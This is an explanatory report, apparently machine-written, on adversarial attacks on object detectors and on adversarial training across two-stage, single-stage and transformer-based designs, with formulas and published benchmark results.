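# How adversarial training works out for two-stage, single-stage and transformer-based object detectors

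## What are the three kinds of detector, and what is adversarial training?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "dog" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, video surveillance and medical imaging depend on detectors. As with networks that classify whole images, an attacker can reduce a detector's accuracy to almost zero by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most effective general defence so far, includes such altered images in the training data. It restores part of the accuracy lost under attack but reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

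Nearly all detectors have two parts, a backbone and a detection head. The backbone is a large network that turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing the image around that point. The detection head is everything after the backbone, and it turns the feature map into boxes and labels. Developers usually start with a backbone that has already been trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

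The kinds of detector differ mainly in their heads. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify them. Single-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict boxes and labels in one pass. DETR-style detectors use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to output a short list of objects directly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) classes DETR as a single-stage detector, whereas *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) treats it as a separate kind. Treating it separately suits a study of training better, because DETR matches its predictions to the true objects differently from both older kinds.

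### One image through each detector

In the original *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a two-stage detector, the backbone shrinks a 1000 by 600 pixel street scene of two cars and a cyclist to a feature map of roughly 60 by 40 positions. A small region proposal network then slides over the map. At every position it starts from nine anchors, which are preset boxes in three sizes and three shapes, so the whole image has about 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object better. When Ren and colleagues used the unadjusted anchors in one test, accuracy fell from 56.8 to 52.1.

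Many of the adjusted boxes now sit on the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the best box that remains. About 2,000 region proposals are left, of which the detector typically uses the best 300 at test time. The second stage cuts out the part of the feature map under each proposal, assigns it a class or "background", and adjusts the box once more. A final round of NMS, run separately for each class, should leave three boxes: two cars and one cyclist.

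SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) has no second stage. It resizes the image to 300 by 300 pixels and makes predictions from six feature maps, which range from 38 by 38 positions to a single position. It uses the finer maps to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects. Each position has four or six anchors, which Liu and colleagues call default boxes. The six maps have 8,732 anchors in total, with 5,776 on the finest map, 2,166 on the next and 790 on the other four combined. For each anchor, the network directly outputs a score for each class, a score for background and four box adjustments. It then drops boxes with scores below 0.01, runs NMS within each class and keeps at most 200 detections.

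YOLO is also a single-stage detector, though its versions differ a good deal. The first predicted only 98 boxes for a 448 by 448 pixel image. Later versions such as YOLOv4 adopted anchors, and more recent ones such as YOLOX have dropped them. Many versions also output a separate objectness score for each box, whereas SSD uses a background class for this purpose.

FCOS is a single-stage detector that uses no anchors. It makes one prediction at each position of five feature maps, whose positions are between 8 and 128 pixels apart. For the street scene at 1333 by 800 pixels, a common input size for current detectors, that gives about 22,000 positions. For each position, FCOS outputs class scores, the distances to the four sides of the box, and a "centre-ness" score. As *DSLA* (2022) explains, centre-ness is 1 at the middle of an object and falls towards 0 away from it, which helps suppress poor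 boxes predicted from positions near an object's edge. NMS still removes duplicate boxes. FCOS differs enough from SSD that *LipSSD* (2026) uses it to check whether a defence designed for SSD also works on another single-stage detector.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither anchors nor NMS. Its backbone reduces the enlarged street scene to a map of 42 by 25 positions. A transformer encoder then updates the features at each position with information from all the others. The decoder starts from 100 learned vectors, called queries. In each decoder layer, the queries exchange information with each other and take in information from the encoded image. A small network then turns each query into either one box with a class or "no object". For the street scene, three queries should produce boxes and the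 other 97 should produce "no object".

DETR can skip NMS because its training penalizes duplicate predictions. Set-prediction matching assigns exactly one query to each true object, and any other query that predicts the same object counts as an error. Carion and colleagues tested this by adding NMS. It helped after the first decoder layer, where each query's prediction can't yet depend on the others, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes.

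| | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | about 20,000 anchors, then up to 300 proposals at test time | 8,732 anchors | about 22,000 positions (1333 × 800 image) | 100 queries |
| Candidates that count as an object in training | first stage: anchors with overlap above 0.7, plus the best anchor for each object | anchors with overlap above 0.5, plus the best anchor for each object | positions inside a true box whose size suits that feature map | exactly one query per object |
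| Loss terms | objectness and box in the first stage, class and box in the second | class and box | class, box and centre-ness | class and box |
| NMS | after each stage | at the end | at the end | none |

In all four designs, empty candidates far outnumber those on objects, and training has to correct for this imbalance. The region proposal network learns from a sample of 256 anchors per image, at most half of them on objects. SSD keeps only the background boxes with the highest loss, up to three for every box on an object. DETR divides the weight of its "no object" term by ten.

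The backbone accounts for much of each system. It holds 23.5 million of the 41.3 million parameters in the standard DETR, and Liu and colleagues found that it takes up about 80% of SSD's computing time. An attack on any of these detectors has to pass through the backbone before it reaches the parts that differ between them.

### Overlap and average precision

The standard measure of the overlap in the table is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a dog is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

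Average precision (AP) builds on this measure. For each class, detections are ranked by confidence, and precision and recall are calculated at each step down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the published figure is the mean over all classes. AP50 counts a detection as correct if its IoU with a true object is at least 0.5. The COCO benchmark's stricter AP is an average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

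Suppose a test set contains two dogs and the detector returns three boxes. The most confident is the shifted box, with an IoU of 0.67. The second matches neither dog, and the third fits the other dog with an IoU of 0.92. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP50 is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. From a threshold of 0.70 upwards, the shifted box counts as an error. Only the third box is then correct, so precision is 1/3 when the detector finds that dog, and the average precision drops to 0.17. At 0.95, no box is correct. AP is the mean over all ten thresholds. Four give 0.83, five give 0.17 and one gives 0, so AP is 0.42. Papers usually multiply by 100 and would report an AP50 of 83 and an AP of 42.

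Papers name these scores differently. The Faster R-CNN and SSD papers mostly use "mAP" for what this report calls AP50, while *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "mAP" only for the average over several thresholds. Most work on robustness uses two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Papers report AP50 for PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and both scores for COCO, which has 80 classes and about seven objects per image.

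### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an image x plus a small perturbation δ, chosen so that the model gives a wrong output. An attack can only make a classifier mislabel the image, but it can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, misplace its box, or detect objects that do not exist.

The perturbation budget ε limits how much any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. Li and colleagues use ε = 8 on PASCAL VOC and ε = 4 on COCO. At a budget of 8, a pixel with the value 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

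To find a harmful perturbation within the budget, an attacker can use the same machinery that trains the network. Training computes how the loss, the measure of the model's error, changes with each weight, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves the pixels so that it rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in repeated small steps:

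$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the perturbation, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, up or down. The clip operation brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. Li and colleagues take 20 steps of size ε/4, so with ε = 8 each step changes a pixel's value by 2.

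PGD's reputation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, so applying the conjecture to detectors is only a reasonable extrapolation.

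A defence can look strong or useless depending on the attack's step size. Earlier studies of detectors had set the step as large as the whole budget. One defence, AARD, had a published AP50 of 41.5 under such an attack on PASCAL VOC. When Li and colleagues shortened the steps but kept the same budget, the score dropped to 0.7, below that of an SSD with no defence. AARD relies on a component that separates altered images from clean ones, which reacted only to large perturbations and so missed a series of small updates.

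Because a detector's loss has several parts, an attacker can choose which part to raise. Three versions of PGD have become standard:

- the classification attack raises the label loss;
- the regression attack raises the box loss;
- the combined attack raises the sum of both, with weights that depend on how many objects of each class the image contains.

Li and colleagues run all three as adaptive attacks, computing the gradient through the complete defended detector with full knowledge of its weights. At ε = 8, any one of the three removes most of an ordinary detector's accuracy. The AP50 of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC falls from 80.4 to 0.1 under the classification attack, 0.2 under the regression attack and 0.0 under the combined attack. SSD falls from 76.2 to 1.3, 5.3 and 1.4 respectively.

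### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a contest between two optimisations. For a detector with weights θ, true labels y and true boxes b, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,b)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big(L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta) + L_{\mathrm{reg}}(x+\delta,\,b;\,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the detection loss most, as an attacker would. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. If the inner maximum were small for an image, no perturbation within the budget could do much harm to detection on that image. In practice, PGD finds a bad perturbation but not provably the worst one, so the trained detector resists known attacks but isn't guaranteed to resist every perturbation within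 the budget.

The formula has the same form for every kind of detector, but the losses in it differ. For Faster R-CNN, the two terms also include the objectness and box losses of the proposal stage. For DETR, they depend on how the matching assigns queries to objects.

Li and colleagues adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN with ordinary backbones. Its AP50 on clean images was 58.5, 22 points below the undefended version. It scored 19.0 under the classification attack, 40.3 under the regression attack and 21.8 under the combined attack. The regression attack does the least damage, partly because AP50 tolerates a somewhat misplaced box. Surprisingly, the combined attack was slightly weaker than the classification attack. A likely reason is that both aims share one perturbation budget, so some pixel changes go towards spoiling boxes when they could have done more harm to labels.

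Long training times have held adversarial training back. An attack with K steps needs K gradient computations before each weight update, so training takes about K + 1 times as long as usual. Carion and colleagues needed three days on 16 graphics processors to train DETR for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). With a ten-step attack, the same run would take more than a month.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, found a way around most of this cost. A single backward pass through the network can deliver the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, and their "free" adversarial training uses both:

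1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss, change the perturbation to raise it, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch as a starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of normal training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, a classifier trained this way with m = 8 kept 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% after conventional seven-step adversarial training. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for the conventional method. However, *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the method still needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10, where standard training can finish in minutes. It is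 still in use, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

The method carries over to detectors with little change, using the detection loss in place of the classification loss. Li and colleagues compared it with ten-step PGD training on a Faster R-CNN whose backbone had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. With m = 4 the two methods were practically equal, with AP50 scores of 32.2 and 32.4 under the classification attack. The choice of m involves a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness. At m = 2 the detector reached 75.7 on clean images but only 25.7 under attack, while m = 6 gave 64.7 and 31.1, both worse than at m = 4.

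### Why the kinds are hard to compare

Published results do not establish a ranking of detectors. Winter and colleagues complain that studies use different datasets, measures of success and ways to limit the perturbation, and Nguyen and colleagues make much the same point about attacks. Even within a single study, two detectors usually differ in more than their heads.

Results on clean images show how much the other differences can matter. Carion and colleagues report an AP of 40.2 on COCO for a standard Faster R-CNN and 42.0 for DETR. When they trained Faster R-CNN for longer and added DETR's extra image cropping and another box loss, it also reached 42.0 with the same type of head. A deeper backbone raised it to 44.0. Increasing SSD's input from 300 to 512 pixels on a side has an effect of similar size, adding 2.5 points on PASCAL VOC. Detectors with the same overall AP can also perform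 differently on large and small objects. At 42.0 each, DETR scores 61.1 on large objects and 20.5 on small ones, while Faster R-CNN scores 53.4 and 26.6.

The same problem affects robust accuracy. In their PASCAL VOC experiments, Li and colleagues trained SSD for 240 epochs on images of 300 by 300 pixels, and Faster R-CNN for 24 epochs on images of 1000 by 600. With ordinary backbones, SSD scored slightly higher under the classification attack, at 20.7 to Faster R-CNN's 19.0. With adversarially pre-trained backbones and adjusted training settings, Faster R-CNN led by 32.2 to 25.2. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher resolution, but the schedules also differed, so we can't tell from these figures how much was due to resolution, schedule or the head. A fair test has to keep the backbone, resolution and schedule the same and change only the head. This is difficult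 for DETR because the original version trained for 500 epochs and the improved Faster R-CNN for 109, and a schedule that suits one may leave the other undertrained.

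## What does the region proposal stage change?

SSD's training loss has only a class term and a box term. Faster R-CNN adds an objectness loss and a second box loss for its proposal network:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{obj}} + L_{\mathrm{box}}^{(1)} + L_{\mathrm{cls}} + L_{\mathrm{box}}^{(2)}$$

An attacker can try to raise any of the four losses. Attacks on the first two create a risk that SSD doesn't have, because the second stage classifies only the regions it receives. An object without a proposal can't appear in the output, however good the classifier is.

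A hypothetical example shows how much lost proposals can matter. Suppose that proposals cover 90% of the objects on clean images and that the second stage correctly labels 70% of the objects it receives. The detector then finds 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of all objects. If an attack cuts coverage to 60% without harming the second stage, the detector finds 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. Raising the second stage's accuracy to 90% would increase this only to 54%, and even a perfect second stage could not exceed 60%. A real attack would usually damage both stages, because they share a backbone. If the second stage's accuracy also fell to 30%, the detector would find only 18% of the objects.

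An object can lose its proposals if their objectness scores fall or if the box adjustments move them away from it. False proposals elsewhere in the image can also displace them by scoring higher, because the detector keeps only about 300.

Small shifts in the proposals do little harm, at least on clean images. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025), a study of detectors that learn new classes incrementally, removed every proposal that overlapped a true object by more than 0.7, and accuracy fell only from 76.4 to 74.5. The second stage learns to correct rough proposals because it trains on them as well as on good ones.

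Poor ranking matters more when the detector keeps few proposals. Ren and colleagues ignored the objectness scores and picked proposals at random. Accuracy fell only from 56.3 to 55.8 with 1,000 proposals, but from 55.1 to 44.6 with 100. An attacker can make the ranking worse than random by pushing the best boxes to the bottom.

### DAG: wrong labels for a dense set of proposals

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It attacks the labels that the second stage assigns, and treats the proposals as a fixed list of targets. For each proposal t with true label l, it picks a wrong label l′ and lowers the sum

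$$\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(x+\delta,\,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x+\delta,\,t_n)\big]$$

where f is the second stage's score for a class before the scores become probabilities. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image. Keep the proposals that overlap a true object by more than 0.1 and have a score above 0.1 for its class.
2. Pair each class with a random wrong class, so that every "dog" proposal might get the target "train".
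3. Find the proposals that still have their correct label, and compute the gradient of the sum over these alone.
4. Scale the gradient so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, and update the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no proposal has its correct label, or for at most 150 rounds.

The attack can fail because the altered image produces new proposals, which the second stage may label correctly. To counter this, Xie and colleagues raised the overlap limit for NMS in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. With so many targets, a new proposal usually lies only a few pixels from one that the attack has already covered, and the wrong label carries over. The attack grew stronger as the proposals became denser.

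On PASCAL VOC, DAG reduced the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.1 to 5.9. Three other versions of the detector fell to between 2.0 and 3.6. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the perturbations lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the pattern caused the damage, not the amount of noise. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, which makes these scores hard to compare with those for PGD at ε = 8.

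### RAP: an attack on the proposal network itself

DAG leaves the proposal network alone. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked it directly. Their method, RAP, lowers the sum of a label loss and a shape loss:

$$\sum_j z_j \log s_j \;+\; \sum_j z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta y_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta w_j-\tau)^2+(\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\big]$$

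The objectness score of a proposal is s, and the four Δ values adjust its position and size. The switch z is 1 for proposals that overlap a true object by more than 0.1 and score above 0.4, and 0 for all others. Lowering the first sum, the label loss, pushes the objectness of good proposals towards zero. Lowering the second, the shape loss, pushes their adjustments towards τ, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000 so that the boxes end up far from the objects. Because the formula adds the two sums without weights, such a large τ gives the shape loss much more influence on the gradient than the label loss.

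The attack runs for up to 210 rounds, stopping early if no good proposals remain or if the image's signal-to-noise ratio falls below 30 decibels. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) treats the 30-decibel limit as roughly equivalent to ε = 8.

RAP's loss includes no object classes, yet the attack is almost as destructive as DAG. On 3,000 COCO images, RAP lowered the AP50 of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1. Versions with four other backbones fell to between 10.5 and 17.3, while random noise lowered AP50 by less than one point. Lost proposals may not explain the whole drop, because the perturbation also changes the feature map that the second stage uses. The second stage may therefore fail even on objects that still have proposals.

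Attacking the proposals doesn't seem to work better than attacking the detector as a whole. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) compared several attacks on Faster R-CNN. DAG reduced its accuracy to 3.56 and RAP to 4.78, both in more than 30 rounds. TOG, a more general attack that also works on single-stage detectors, reduced it to 2.64 in 10 rounds. Other work has also targeted the proposal network, such as *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), which designs patterns for real objects that both suppress proposals and distort their boxes.

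### The same attacks on detectors without proposals

DAG and RAP also work against single-stage detectors, although *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* states that they can attack only Faster R-CNN. Zhang and Wang ran both attacks on four single-stage detectors: SSD, its relatives RFB and FSSD, and YOLOv3. DAG reduced AP50 to between 0.1 and 0.4, and RAP reduced it to between 6.6 and 8.7. The original algorithms are written for a proposal network. They probably work without one because their losses need only a list of boxes with scores, and a single-stage detector's anchors can serve as that list.

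DAG should be simpler to run on SSD. SSD classifies the same 8,732 anchors on every image of a given size, so altering the image can't produce new candidates that the attack has missed. Adversarial training also helps against both attacks. Trained with Zhang and Wang's method, MTD, the four detectors scored between 27.4 and 29.4 under DAG and between 44.3 and 48.7 under RAP.

Images made to fool Faster R-CNN lower the accuracy of other detectors much less. In *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), DAG images that reduced Faster R-CNN to an accuracy of 5 on PASCAL VOC left SSD at 72. CenterNet, which has neither anchors nor proposals, scored between 65 and 75 depending on its backbone. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) shows the same contrast in a few example images, even though its Faster R-CNN and SSD both use VGG-16. The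 DAG perturbations are therefore specific to the detector they were computed on, but detectors without proposals also have the weakness they exploit.

### How attacked proposals affect training

In adversarial training, the second stage trains on the proposals that the proposal network generates from attacked images. This trains it to label false proposals as background and to correct displaced ones. Training only on proposals from clean images would expose it to fewer of these errors.

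Torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, is an important exception because its second-stage code adds the true boxes to the proposals during training. Even if an attack removes every proposal for a dog, the second stage can still train on a perfect box around the dog. No such box is available at test time, so training never fully reproduces the most serious failure, in which an object has no proposals. The second stage couldn't repair that failure anyway.

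Only the proposal network can learn to keep proposing a region for the dog. Its training targets stay the same under attack because they depend on the overlap between the anchors and the true boxes, which a perturbation doesn't change. The second stage's targets are less stable because its training examples depend on where the proposals are. An attack therefore changes both which regions the second stage trains on and how they look.

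### Gradients that stop at the proposals

The proposal stage also affects how well the training attack can be computed. Let L₂ be the second stage's loss, F the feature map and P the coordinates of the proposals. A change to the image x affects L₂ along two paths:

$$\frac{dL_2}{dx} = \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial F}\,\frac{dF}{dx} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial P}\,\frac{dP}{dx}$$

The first path runs through the features inside each proposal, and the second through the position of the proposal. Most training code ignores the second. Ren and colleagues describe a joint training method that they call approximate because it treats proposals as fixed boxes. It gave results close to those of their main method, which trains the two stages in turn, and trained in 25 to 50% less time. An exact version would have to differentiate the step that cuts out each region with respect to the region's coordinates.

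Torchvision uses the same approximation. Its proposal network code blocks gradients from flowing back through the box adjustments when it calculates the proposals, and through the objectness scores when it ranks and filters the proposals.

Omitting the gradients through the proposal coordinates does little harm when training on clean images. In adversarial training, however, PGD normally uses the gradients that the training code provides, so it can't account for how moving a proposal would affect the second stage. In principle, this makes the attack weaker than it could be.

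The effect is probably small, for two reasons. First, the proposal network's own losses still provide gradients, so an attack that includes them can damage proposals directly. Second, NMS and the cut-off at 300 proposals either keep a box or delete it, so they offer almost no useful gradient even without the block.

A limited search found no study that measures the effect. If it is large, published robust accuracies for two-stage detectors would be too high, because the attacks used for testing would have the same weakness. Li and colleagues, whose backbone study supplies the main results for Faster R-CNN, describe their attacks as using the "full gradient of the final loss". The loss they write out has one label term and one box term, so it is unclear whether the classification attack also targets the objectness loss. If it doesn't, it can harm the proposals only through the shared features.

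### Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC

The AP50 scores below are for Faster R-CNN at ε = 8 with a ResNet-50 backbone, a standard image classifier. None of the backbones had adversarial training before the detector was built. SGD and AdamW are common algorithms for updating a network's weights.

| Training | Optimiser | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
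| Clean images only | standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, backbone from ImageNet | SGD | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial, backbone from ImageNet | AdamW | 48.4 | 18.3 | 36.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial, backbone from a detector trained on clean VOC images | SGD | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Adversarial, backbone from a detector trained on clean VOC images | AdamW | 54.2 | 20.0 | 39.1 | 22.2 |

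Plain adversarial training scored 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under the classification attack, partly because Li and colleagues trained the detector on clean VOC images before the 24 epochs of adversarial training. With the same optimiser but starting from the ordinary ImageNet backbone, the detector scored 14 points lower on clean images and 3 points lower under the classification attack.

More elaborate training methods made little difference. MTD and CWAT, both developed on single-stage detectors, produced scores within 1.5 points of the plain method's. Training for longer helped slightly, and adversarial pre-training of the backbone helped much more, as discussed in a later section.

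Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, corrects each box twice, but this gave it no apparent advantage under the regression attack over SSD, which corrects each box once. After plain adversarial training, both kept 69% of their clean scores under this attack, with Faster R-CNN falling from 58.5 to 40.3 and SSD from 54.8 to 37.7. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN kept 32% and SSD kept 38%. This difference is consistent with proposals being an extra point of failure, but the two detectors also differed in input resolution and training schedule.

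### Which stage fails under attack?

Final AP scores can't show whether a two-stage detector missed an object because it had no proposal or because the second stage rejected it. In a separate experiment on COCO, Li and colleagues examined the types of error that adversarially trained detectors made under attack. Missed objects and confusion between objects and background were the main errors for Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a faster-training relative of DETR. Lost proposals could explain the missed objects in Faster R-CNN, but not in FCOS or DN-DETR, which have no proposal stage.

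A more direct test would be to swap the proposals, running the second stage on an attacked image with proposals from the clean version, and the reverse. If clean proposals restored most of the accuracy, the proposal network would be the main weakness. Ren and colleagues made a similar swap without any attack. They trained a second stage on proposals from an older method, Selective Search, and tested it with proposals from their network. Accuracy fell from 58.7 to 56.8, which they attributed to the mismatch between training and testing.

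It would also be useful to measure proposal recall under attack, the share of true objects that still have at least one proposal. The measured values would replace the 90% and 60% in the invented example. The overlap required to count a proposal would have to be fairly low, since the second stage can correct rough boxes. Ren and colleagues caution that proposal recall is only loosely related to final accuracy, so this measurement couldn't replace the swap.

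A limited search found no such measurements, and no work from 2025 or 2026 that adversarially trains the proposal network and the second stage separately. The closest was *AdROD* (2026), a defence for the detectors in self-driving cars. It adapts a Faster R-CNN using a hypernetwork, a network that generates weight changes for another network. The changes apply to the backbone, the proposal network and the second stage together, so the results don't show how much each stage contributes to the detector's robustness.

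## What do anchors and dense predictions change?

Faster R-CNN can't detect an object that loses all its region proposals. SSD and anchor-based YOLO versions have no proposal stage. They score every anchor directly, so an attacker can target thousands of separate predictions, most of which should be "background".

### How SSD matches anchors to objects

Before SSD can learn from an image, every anchor needs a target. Liu and colleagues first match each true object with the anchor that overlaps it most, so that every object has at least one. They then add every anchor whose IoU with a true object is above 0.5. A matched anchor must predict the object's class and the four adjustments that fit the anchor to the true box. Every other anchor must predict "background" and has no box target. An earlier method, MultiBox, matched only one anchor to each object. Matching several makes learning easier,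 because the network doesn't have to choose one among anchors that fit almost equally well.

Most anchors are background because an anchor must fit an object in position, size and shape at once. For example, if a square object 112 pixels wide is centred on a position of SSD's 10 by 10 feature map, the basic anchor there is about the same size and fits almost perfectly. The basic anchors 30 pixels to the left, right, top and bottom have an IoU of 0.58 with the object and also match. The diagonal neighbours have an IoU of 0.37 and count as background. Including anchors of other shapes and sizes, some of them on the next finer map, about 20 match. The object fills 14% of a 300 by 300 pixel image but matches only about 0.2% of the 8,732 anchors.

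The loss for one image is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{matched}} \big[-\log p_i(\text{true class}) + \text{box error}_i\big] \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}} -\log p_i(\text{background})\Big)$$

where N is the number of matched anchors and p is the probability that the network gives to a class. If all 8,700 background anchors counted, they would swamp the 20 matched ones. With SSD's limit of three per match, only the 60 with the highest loss count in this example.

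This rule should help adversarial training. When an attack pushes a background anchor towards "person", the anchor's loss rises, so SSD is more likely to include it among the 60 it trains on. As in a region proposal network, the attack does not change the matches.

### Hiding an object and inventing one

To hide an object, an attacker must suppress every anchor that covers it, because one anchor with a high score and a reasonable box is enough for a correct detection. If an attack suppressed each of 20 anchors with 90% probability, independently of the others, it would suppress all 20 only 12% of the time.

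The anchors on one object tend to fail together because they draw on nearly the same features from the same backbone, so one perturbation can lower all their scores. Zhang and Wang found that a perturbation budget of only 2 reduced an ordinary SSD's AP50 from about 72 to about 4. Their example images show wrong labels, missed objects and detections of objects that aren't there.

Small objects have less of this redundancy. SSD's smallest square anchors are 30 pixels wide, so a 15-pixel object has an IoU of at most 0.25 with them and gets only its one guaranteed match. Zhang and Wang list small objects among the cases that remain difficult after adversarial training.

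An attacker needs to change the prediction at only one background anchor to create a false detection. If each background prediction had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, SSD's 8,732 anchors would produce about nine false detections per image, FCOS's roughly 22,000 positions would produce 22, and DETR's 100 queries would produce 0.1. These figures ignore NMS, which would merge false detections in the same place. They also assume the same false-alarm rate for each detector, although the detectors learn about background in different ways.

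Such errors may not lower AP, because it depends on how detections rank by confidence. A false detection lowers AP only if it scores higher than some correct detection of the same class. Nine false pedestrian detections that score just below all the correct ones would leave AP unchanged, even though a car might brake for them.

### YOLO's separate objectness score

Because of SSD's background class, its class loss covers both what an object is and whether there is one. YOLOv4 separates the two questions. Its loss has three parts:

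$$L = L_{\mathrm{objectness}} + L_{\mathrm{box}} + L_{\mathrm{class}}$$

YOLO's objectness loss covers all predicted boxes, with a reduced weight for those that contain no object. Its box and class losses cover only boxes that contain one. At test time, YOLO multiplies the objectness score by the class probability to get the confidence of a detection.

An attack on YOLOv4's class loss can make the detector label a car as a cyclist, but it can't directly make the detector miss the car or detect one that isn't there. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) compared attacks on different YOLOv4 losses using KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car. The model's clean AP50 was 80.1. With ten PGD steps at ε = 8, attacking the class loss lowered AP50 by 9.6 points and attacking the box loss lowered it by 10.7, while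 attacking the objectness loss lowered it by 55.8. Attacking all three losses together lowered it by 55.5 points, slightly less than attacking objectness alone. On a subset of COCO with eight traffic-related classes, the drops were less than 4 points each for the class and box attacks and 47.1 points for the objectness attack.

A classification attack is therefore a much harder test for SSD than for YOLOv4, and it reduces SSD's AP50 almost to zero. Testing YOLOv4 with only the classification and regression attacks would make it seem far more robust than it is. In Choi and Tian's example images, the objectness attack mainly produced false detections, as expected with so many background boxes available.

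### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

NMS is a fixed rule with no weights, so adversarial training can only change the boxes and scores that NMS receives.

In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) exploited NMS's dependence on overlap by shrinking the predicted boxes. Two boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS normally deletes one of them. If an attack shrinks both to a width of 15 pixels, they no longer touch and both survive. Doing this across the image fills the output with tiny false detections. The attack raised the share of false positives to 99.9% and reduced mean average precision to 0. Wang and colleagues also attacked detectors whose weights they didn't know by computing perturbations on several detectors at once. They carried out the attack with printed posters as well.

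*Phantom Sponges* (2022) targets speed instead of accuracy. It uses a single perturbation that works on many different images to add phantom objects to YOLO's predictions while preserving the original detections. The extra boxes slow the detector because NMS compares boxes with each other. In the worst case, NMS makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 38 million for 8,732. SSD normally avoids this by first dropping boxes with scores below 0.01, after which NMS takes about 1.7 milliseconds per image. This filter no longer helps if an attack raises the scores of thousands of boxes above the threshold.

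Standard robustness scores would miss much of this damage, since AP does not measure running time. The two attacks also work differently from the PGD attacks that most defences train on. Training that keeps background scores low might help against both, because low-scoring boxes never reach NMS. DETR has no NMS, so neither attack applies to it in this form.

### MTD: training on the worse of two attacks

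Zhang and Wang made the first serious attempt to train single-stage detectors against attacks. They began by showing that an attack on one part of the loss also harms the other. Raising the class loss of an ordinary SSD made its boxes less accurate, and raising the box loss made its labels less accurate. Both parts rely on the same backbone, so weaknesses there affect both.

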